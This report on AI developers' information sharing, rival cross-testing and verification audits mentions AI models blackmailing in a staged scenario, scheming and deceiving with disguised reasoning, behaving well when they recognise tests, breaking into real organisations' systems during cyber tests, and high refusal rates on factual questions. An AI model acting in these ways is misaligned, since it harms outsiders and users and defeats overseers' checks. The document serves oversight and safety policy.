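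Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It then lapsed for four days, until President Trump signed a renewal through September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A third short extension followed, and in late November 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

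Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, will not accept a long renewal without a ban on the government pressuring social media companies. The House's defence bill contains a ten-year renewal and the Senate's does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, but he could still object to a quick vote, as he has before.

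Accounts differ on whether sharing fell when its legal protection first lapsed. About a month into the lapse, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency said that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). An opinion article, CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), claimed that the volume in formal channels had dropped by more than 70 percent. Its author works for a security company and does not identify the data. The official gave no figures either, and had some reason to sound calm.

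Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, is probably the best source on the effects of the Act's lapses. A year after the first one, he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies that already knew each other seem to have kept sharing, but new projects are more vulnerable to a lapse. The Treasury's Gold Eagle, a clearing house for AI-related cyber threats, depends on the Act's protections, according to industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

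### The three cases compared

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first lasting exchange | 16 months after the crash | 9 months after the accident | More than a year after the directive |
| Immunity | For people who report unintentional violations | None from the regulator | For companies, from 2015 |
| Neutral recipient | NASA, then MITRE for pooled data | INPO, which all the utilities fund | Industry centres, and a federal agency from 2016 |
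| Regulator in the background | The FAA | The NRC | Strong in banking, weak in much of technology |
| Shared liability | None | Every reactor owner helps pay for a major accident | None |
| Competition among members | Strong | Very little at first | Strong in many industries |

In all three industries, the first exchange that lasted had a neutral recipient from the start. Immunity was less consistent. Pilots had it when they began reporting to NASA, cybersecurity companies shared for sixteen years without a statute granting it, and nuclear utilities never got it from the NRC. Aviation gives the clearest evidence that the recipient matters, since the FAA had offered immunity in 1975 and still needed NASA to receive the reports. This suggests that AI developers should choose who receives their reports before they lobby for a new law.

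Government was involved in all three cases too. The FAA created the aviation system and pays for it, and the NRC could have imposed its own solution if INPO had failed. Cybersecurity relied the most on voluntary effort, and Congress later made reporting compulsory there.

### How far the cases apply to AI developers

Electricity companies in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories, at prices that state regulators approved, so a utility that admitted a fault did not lose customers to its neighbors. AI developers face what Felstead calls "hypercompetitive dynamics", and a business customer can often switch models within weeks. INPO survived when many states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, but by then utilities had been inspecting each other for over fifteen years and their insurance depended on it. Its survival shows that an established exchange can withstand competition,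 but not that fierce rivals could have started one.

Airlines are a better precedent because they were already competing hard on fares and routes when they pooled their data, almost thirty years after Congress deregulated the industry. But passengers rarely compare airlines' safety records before they book, and airlines avoid advertising that they are safer than a rival. Some AI developers do present themselves as the safer choice, so they could gain from a competitor's bad record.

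AI developers can also hide failures more easily than airlines can. An airline cannot conceal a crash, but an AI agent that escapes its test environment may leave traces only in its developer's own logs. Near misses in aviation are a closer match, because a crew that descends too early and recovers might tell nobody. Pilots report these anyway, partly because a controller may have noticed and the stamped strip they get for reporting protects them.

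An exchange between developers could borrow that idea by accepting confidential reports from individual engineers as well as from companies. The on-call staff at OpenAI who saw the alert on 27 June could have filed one that night. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, but engineers are more likely to fear their employer, which can often work out from internal records who wrote a report. The immunity would therefore have to come from the developers, who would promise not to look for the author or punish anyone for reporting.

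Nuclear utilities let INPO's inspectors into their plants, so INPO does not have to rely on what a utility chooses to tell it. The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at each site. AI developers have started to admit outside assessors but can still decide how much those assessors see.

Immunity for pilots only works because the FAA can take away their licences. No federal agency in the United States has comparable power over AI developers, so none has much to offer in return for a report. State attorneys general can offer leniency. California's could, for example, seek lower penalties for incidents that a developer promptly reported to the victim and to an exchange, though the next attorney general might not keep to that.

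Shared liability is the hardest part to copy. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, which hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and its rivals may have gained customers. A law that made every developer help pay for a very large AI accident would give them the same reason to watch each other that utilities have. But the cost would be harder to predict than that of a reactor accident, which utilities can roughly estimate, because developers would be promising to pay for failures that nobody has seen yet.

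## Testing each other's models

A developer that lets a rival test its model may hear about a fault before it causes an incident. The two companies first have to agree on which model to test, which safeguards to switch off, what access to give, who runs the tests, who may publish the results and who pays for any damage.

### Six choices before a test

Each choice has a cautious option and a bolder one that usually finds more.

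| Choice | What the bolder option adds | What it could give a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Released or unreleased model | Flaws the maker can still fix before customers meet them | How good the next product is, and roughly when it will go on sale |
| Safeguards on or off | How the model behaves when its filters fail | Which filters the maker depends on most |
| Answers only, or reasoning and internal files too | Signs that the model plans to deceive, and clues to the cause | Material for copying the model, and hints about its training |
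| A neutral tester or the rival's own staff | Testers who know how similar models fail | Whatever its staff remember afterwards |
| Publication with or without the maker's consent | Findings that the maker cannot bury | A chance to advertise a competitor's flaws |
| Damage left open or assigned beforehand | Tests of agents that could do real harm | Very little |

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and surround it with filters that block what gets past that training. Testers can find out how safe the product is with the filters on and, if the developer switches them off, how much that safety depends on them. Testing without the filters also leaves dangerous answers on the testers' computers, so the contract should cover how testers store and delete those answers.

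Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read it may catch a model planning to deceive someone even when the final answer looks innocent. But a competitor could use the same text to train a cheaper copy, so some developers hide it from customers.

A model that only writes text is unlikely to harm outsiders during a test, but an agent that uses software could, which raises the question of who would compensate them.

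### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. It came out on 27 August, the same day OpenAI published its own findings (OpenAI, 2025). The companies had exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings.

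| | Anthropic tested OpenAI | OpenAI tested Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, with some filters relaxed | The same |
| Could testers read the model's reasoning? | No | Yes |
| Main tests | Long conversations with a Claude agent posing as a user; staged dilemmas; sabotage tasks under a monitor's watch | Conflicting instructions; jailbreaks; factual questions; scheming |
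| Scale | About 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns in the main test | 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each; 13 scheming tasks, run 100 times each |

Anthropic's researchers found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". They judged o3 to be about as well behaved as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried them more. When their standing instructions encouraged it, these two models often helped simulated users who asked about drugs, spyware or terrorist attacks, and a simple request was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them too readily.

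One fictional scenario gave models a chance to blackmail someone. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other models.

OpenAI found that the two Claude models were good at sticking to a company's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both matched o3's perfect score in a test of keeping a password secret. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. But after reading many of the answers in the largest jailbreak test, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automated grader.

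In tests of factual knowledge without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 refused far fewer. In one test it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, though it also made up more facts.

The scheming tests put models in situations where they could gain by lying or cheating. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Even 100 runs of a task leave some uncertainty, because a model that schemes 3 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of not scheming in any of them.

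### How much the tests found

Both companies rightly warned readers not to use the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude. In about 6 percent of conversations in its main test, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software, almost certainly because of Anthropic's set-up. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the API its tools relied on.

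OpenAI had similar problems. It had developed most of its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. In a test where the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, OpenAI left out a type of instruction that its own models accept and Claude does not. With that instruction, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the published comparison made OpenAI's models look weaker than they would be in normal use.

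The 2025 exercise gives only modest support to the argument for joint testing, which is that a rival catches what a developer's own staff overlook. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, although it valued tests in areas it had paid less attention to, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but they name only broad areas, such as robustness and following instructions.

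OpenAI's researchers read the reasoning of both companies' models and noticed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words associated with deception even while it deceived someone. This may be the most useful finding, because developers monitor reasoning to catch deception and need to know when a model's reasoning is hard to interpret. Anthropic could not have made such a finding about OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not provide access to their reasoning, so Anthropic had to drop its tests that depend on it.

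### Why they tested only released models

OpenAI pointed out that it had not yet released GPT-5 when the tests took place, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Neither company explained why that excluded GPT-5 from the tests.

Testing released models required hardly any new arrangements, because each company already sold access to its models and their abilities and release dates were public. To test GPT-5 in June, before OpenAI launched it in early August, the companies would have needed legal advice on the antitrust risk, a way to keep the results from Anthropic's product teams, and an agreement on what OpenAI would do if Anthropic found something serious. Nothing they published suggests they had settled any of this.

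Because of this caution, the results were already becoming outdated when the companies published them. By then both had released newer models, and OpenAI said GPT-5 was substantially better on sycophancy, misuse and invented facts.

Access was also fragile. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. It accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The researchers would be better off with a contract that keeps their access separate from the companies' commercial disputes.

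A later dispute shows that companies can agree on such terms even when their leaders dislike each other. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. In December OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to continue the supply, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. SpaceX is a paying customer, so OpenAI had more reason to compromise than it would over a safety test.

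### Whether anyone has done it again

Neither company seems to have published a second round by early December 2026. Lawyers for both worked on a binding contract in early 2026, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of The Information's story. *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, reports that the draft explicitly excluded unreleased models.

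Accounts differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way in late September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. SBS quotes a person familiar with the talks who did not know whether the companies had reached a final agreement before the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment, so the outcome of the talks appears to be unknown to outsiders.

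On 15 September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that rival developers review each other's models before release, much as scientists review each other's papers. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing safety at the time, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI gave no details of what they were working on. Nobody has reported that Google, Meta or SpaceX has joined a cross-test like the one in 2025.

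Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that they expected closely coordinated exercises with other developers to be a small part of their testing, because the logistics take a lot of work and each tester has to learn how to use an unfamiliar model. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool based on an idea similar to the one behind its auditing agent, and tried it on fourteen models, including several from rivals.

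A developer can run a tool like Petri on a competitor's released model as an ordinary customer. Under an agreement, the competitor also relaxes its filters, and the two companies can discuss the results before publication. The agreement also gives the testers permission, which they need because the competitor might otherwise close their account for repeatedly asking about explosives.

### Testing through a government or another neutral party

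Even the 2025 exercise was arranged with some neutral help from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo examine some unreleased models, ITPro reports, whereas its draft deal with Anthropic excluded them. OpenAI is therefore willing to show an outsider an unreleased model if the outsider doesn't sell a competing one.

Governments had gained access of this kind earlier. In August 2024 the US government's testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports comparing each model with others,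 including models from the competing company. Because one team ran the same tests on both companies' models, the comparison was fairer than one either developer could make alone.

In 2025, CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

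Other developers do not automatically get these results. CAISI promised feedback to the company whose model it tests but made no public promise to warn that company's rivals, though the full agreements are not public and may include one. Competitors learned about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent when OpenAI wrote about them in September 2025, but developers of similar agents could have used the details as soon as OpenAI had fixed the flaws. An institute could offer developers a standard clause that lets it describe the general form of a flaw to other developers after a set number of days, without naming the company.

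The institutes also work together in an international network that they launched in November 2024. Its members have run several joint exercises:

- In a pilot in 2024, they ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results.
- In an exercise on languages, they tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages, from Cantonese to Kiswahili.
- In 2025 they tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

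The network's exercises are mainly about how to test models. They show that small differences in set-up can give teams different results from the same model, as happened when Anthropic's tools caused problems for OpenAI's models. OpenAI wants more standard tools for this reason and thinks the US and UK institutes are well placed to help. But the exercises do not give the network's members a right to see any developer's unreleased model.

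Congress may make some of this compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. InfoCom reports that senators from both parties were also drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the Secretary of Commerce subject new models to safety tests before release, and that OpenAI supports both bills.

Government testing cannot entirely replace testing by rivals. The US institute concentrates on national security, so it has less reason to run tests like Anthropic's, which examined whether a model encourages a user's delusions. A government can also change its institute's priorities after an election. Rivals keep a direct commercial interest in finding each other's mistakes, although that interest is also a reason to be careful about letting them publish what they find.

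### When the test itself does the damage

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as early as April. Models from Meta and Google also reached real companies' systems in misconfigured tests. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, had run several of these tests.

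People disagree about whether to call these events escapes. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes Anthropic's models as having escaped, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that they technically did not, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. The organisations whose systems the models entered were harmed either way, but the difference matters for liability. Suspicion falls on the model and its maker if the model broke through a working barrier, and on whoever set up the test if there was no barrier.

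If developers all hire one neutral contractor to test their models, they don't have to show them to rivals, but a mistake in the contractor's standard set-up can recur in every client's tests. Such a mistake could also be easier to fix, since a single correction protects all the clients, but only if the contractor may tell them about it. A confidentiality clause that forbids the contractor to discuss one client's tests with another could prevent that warning. Developers should exempt faults in the test environment from such clauses.

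Developers also need a common standard for containment. A sensible minimum would require someone who did not build the test environment to check before each run that the model cannot reach anything outside it. It would also require someone to watch the run, with the authority to stop it. Today a developer that sends its model to a rival or a contractor depends on the recipient's precautions and may not know what they are. Under a common standard, the developer could ask for the record of the check.

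When a model under test enters an outsider's system, the developer, the rival and the contractor may each assume that another of them will warn the victim. The contract should name one company that must do so. The company that runs the test environment is the obvious choice, because it holds the logs and will usually notice first. If it cannot tell whose system the model entered, the developer should help find out.

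The contract should also settle who pays for damage caused during a test. Suppose developer A tests developer B's agent, and the agent gets into a hospital's network and causes $10 million of damage. A blames B's model, while B blames A's test environment. The hospital can sue both companies whatever their contract says, but the contract determines which of them bears the cost. One workable rule is that the company that ran the test environment pays, unless the model's developer hid a danger it knew about. This puts the cost on the company best able to prevent the accident. If a small contractor runs the test, it may not have $10 million, so it would need insurance or a guarantee from the developer that hired it.

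### What a first test needs, and what a test before release adds

Two developers could arrange a first test in a few weeks if they limit it to released models that only write text. A short letter could cover most of what they need.

| | First test of a released model | Added for a test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Named testers whose accounts stay open when they ask dangerous questions | Confidentiality about the model's existence, abilities and launch date |
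| Tester | The rival's safety staff | A neutral tester, or staff who have no contact with the rival's product teams |
| Access | An API, and a list of the filters that are off | A fixed version of the model, and notice of later changes |
| Use of answers | Safety work only, with no training of a competing model | The same, with tighter limits on copies |
| Results | A draft for the maker before publication | Enough time to fix problems, and a written reply before launch |

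The 2025 exercise had most of the items in the middle column, and it worked without a new law or organisation. Once the tests involve agents that can use software, the companies should add the containment check, the duty to warn and the rule on damage, even if the model has been on sale for a year.

Testing a model before release is more useful than testing it afterward, because the maker can still change the model. But makers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so the version customers get may differ from the one the tester examined. The tester should be able to repeat its most important tests on the final version. It also needs enough time, since a company that hands over a model two days before launch will learn very little it can use.

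The hardest question is what happens when the tester finds a serious problem. Musk said that if a developer released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing may be unstable, because a company can avoid having such a warning on record by not taking part. But a developer already runs this risk whenever its own staff or an outside assessor finds a flaw before launch.

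The tester should not have the power to stop a release, since a rival could abuse that power and the two companies would come close to an agreement on when to sell. The maker should decide alone whether to release the model, and should give the tester its reasons in writing. If the maker releases the model despite the tester's finding, the tester could then publish it after an agreed period, without the details that would help an attacker.

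## Checking that a rival keeps its word

A developer that promises to test its models before release, or to keep its training runs below a certain size, will say that it is doing so, and its rivals need some way to check. When companies deal with each other repeatedly, each also has less reason to break a promise if the others are more likely to notice. How likely they are to notice depends mostly on what was promised. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but few outsiders can see what its engineers have been running.

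### Five promises, from easiest to hardest to check

| Promise | Evidence | Who could see it | How a developer could fake it, or a checker could miss a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | The report | Anyone | The report leaves out the worst findings |
| Run a named test before release | Test logs and a record of the exact model version | An assessor who can repeat the test | The developer tests a different version, or the model recognises the test and behaves well |
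| Limit who can reach the model weights | Access lists and server logs | The security team, or an auditor on site | Somebody makes a copy that no log covers |
| Train below a compute limit | Hours of chip use, electricity use and cloud bills | The data centre's operator, or an auditor with its records | The developer rents chips elsewhere or splits one run into several |
| Not use a model inside the company | Logs of all internal use | Staff, or evaluators with access like theirs | Staff use a renamed copy, or a smaller model trained on its answers |

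Developers can evade even the easiest promise. OpenAI published incident reports, but it told California about far more incidents than those reports covered. Developers who promise each other a report should therefore agree on what it must contain.

If developers agree to use a particular test, they should also agree on the model version, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. An assessor can repeat the test, but some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough.

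A compute limit caps the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments use such thresholds because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. A common threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ operations. But a company with better algorithms can build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a rival may stay under the limit and still pull ahead.

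A promise not to use a model internally is the hardest to check, because a breach may leave no trace outside the company. The temptation to break it is also strong when the model could speed up the company's own research. Anthropic has set a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, according to a brief item in EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). To be sure that nobody at Anthropic had used a model during the wait, OpenAI would need someone who could search Anthropic's logs and knew which systems to search.

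### Reading documents and questioning staff

Auditors can start with documents and interviews, which need no new technology. Suppose a developer has promised that none of its agents will reach the internet without a person's approval. An audit could go like this:

1. The auditor and the developer write down the exact claim, and the systems and dates it covers.
2. The auditor collects the internal rule, the approvals and the agents' logs.
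3. It compares them. If an agent contacted a website on a day without an approval, the developer has to explain why.
4. It interviews engineers without their managers and asks what the records leave out.
5. It reports its findings, along with anything it asked for and did not get.

METR and Redwood Research tried a version of this kind of checking at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the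 fixes, so a rival would still have to trust OpenAI's claim.

Auditors also need enough time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

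### Counting chip-hours

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which makes it much easier to detect than a private conversation with a model. An auditor can compare what a data centre did with what the developer declared:

1. The operator lists every chip in the data centre.
2. It provides records of how many hours each chip was busy.
3. The developer lists its runs and the chip-hours each one used.
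4. The auditor adds up the developer's figures and asks about any chip-hours they do not explain.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours. The developer declares runs that used 63 million, and the chips were idle or under repair for another 3 million, which leaves 6 million unexplained.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million chip-hours. The unexplained hours are far too few for a secret run of that size but would be enough for one about a twelfth as large. Records like these are therefore much better for detecting breaches of a high limit than of a low one.

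They also do not cover chips in a data centre the auditor does not know about. Belfield proposes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number, with random audits of who holds it. He also wants auditors of the largest data centres to receive regular, anonymised usage reports. Operators already keep records of who uses their chips, if only for billing, so developers could start with those. These records show how much a company spends and how soon its next model may be ready, so an auditor would have to read them on the rival's behalf.

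Belfield also describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking whether the usage reports are true. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. If a secret run occupied 5 percent of the chips, 60 challenges would have about a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. The auditor would still have to rule out that the chip was busy with a declared run.

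### Chips that report what they ran

Some chips can already prove to a distant user which software started on them. Engineers call this remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When a program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The checker sends a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
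4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its key.
5. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

Cloud companies use remote attestation to assure customers that a server is running in a protected mode, and Nvidia's AI chips have supported it since the H100. Using it to verify a pacing agreement is still a research proposal. A developer would have to provide attestation for a training run across tens of thousands of chips, and the rival would still need to know that the developer had no other chips.

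The owner of a chip can also attack it physically. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from a server with a recent Intel processor. They then used the keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips too. A cloud customer may be willing to trust the server's owner, but here the owner is the company under suspicion. Attestation between rivals would therefore also need seals, cameras or inspections to show that nobody had opened the machines.

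### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to show that its model had passed a safety test without handing over the model:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, so that it cannot swap the model later.
2. It agrees with the rival on the test and how to score it.
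3. It runs the test and computes a proof that the score came from the model with that fingerprint.
4. The rival checks the proof and learns the score, but nothing about the weights.

Cryptographic proof that an output came from a particular model is mathematically sound but very slow to produce. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reported that proving a single use of a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine, and frontier models are generally thought to be far larger.

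Even with faster proofs, the rival would know only that a certain model had passed the test, not that customers or staff were using that model. A developer could keep a well-behaved model for the test and use another for everything else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Some rely on features inside chips, some on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that governments could eventually combine these methods, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. For now, developers mostly have to rely on audits, repeated tests and computing records.

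### How many runs an auditor has to check

A developer may run agents many thousands of times a month, and an auditor cannot read every log. It can pick some at random. Suppose 2 percent of the runs break a rule. The chance that one randomly chosen run is clean is 0.98, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor therefore finds at least one breach with probability

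1 − 0.98ⁿ.

A check of 50 runs has about a 64 percent chance of finding a breach, and a check of 150 has about a 95 percent chance. These odds barely change whether the developer had ten thousand runs or a million, so an auditor with a small staff can check a very large company.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the runs it checks. If it overlooks half of them, perhaps because the monitoring system did not record what the agent did, the probability of catching a breach in 150 runs falls from 95 to 78 percent. Random checks also work badly for rare events. If only one run in 10,000 breaks the rule, checking 150 runs gives a 1.5 percent chance of finding a breach. That is acceptable for a rule about routine paperwork but useless for a promise not to train one particular model.

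A bigger problem arises when the developer writes the list, because it can leave out breaches. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 runs broke the rule and it leaves out 190 of them. The auditor then draws from 9,810 runs, only ten of which are breaches, and a sample of 150 has about a 14 percent chance of including at least one. If the developer leaves out all 200, the auditor will find no breaches even if it reads every log on the list.

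The auditor therefore has to check the developer's list of runs before it checks the runs themselves. It can compare the list with chip-hours, network traffic and billing records, which are harder to falsify together because they come from different systems. Before choosing which runs to check, the auditor should also have the developer finalize the list, so that the developer cannot remove the chosen runs. Even then, an agent's run may use too little computing power for the auditor to notice that it is missing from the list.

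Employees may know about work that a company's records leave out. A hidden project needs engineers, and one of them may tell an auditor about it if the auditor can talk to staff freely. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but a company's breach of a private promise to a competitor may not count as one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to

Embedded evaluators can use most of the methods that work today, because they spend weeks or months inside the company. Apollo Research argued in September that outsiders need the same level of access as employees. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

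Anthropic had already given one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Anthropic's October contract with METR extended the idea to a team of six with the right to publish.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. The four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are considerably narrower.

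| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions | OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores | Saved versions of the model, records of the run and monitoring data | It covers one run, though METR chooses what to look for in it |
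| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and training runs | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará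 investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee who knows that OpenAI left a run off the list would therefore have to report it through OpenAI or find a way around the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

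Employees may also be afraid to talk. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Outsiders cannot judge whether this was fair, but the dismissals could make other employees more cautious either way.

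OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. OpenAI's points are a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but they do not explain why Anthropic could offer more a month earlier.

Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

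Assessors can publish more freely than they could a few months ago. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report after the summer pilot, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can publicly explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and say whether OpenAI granted it.

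OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the pilot, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

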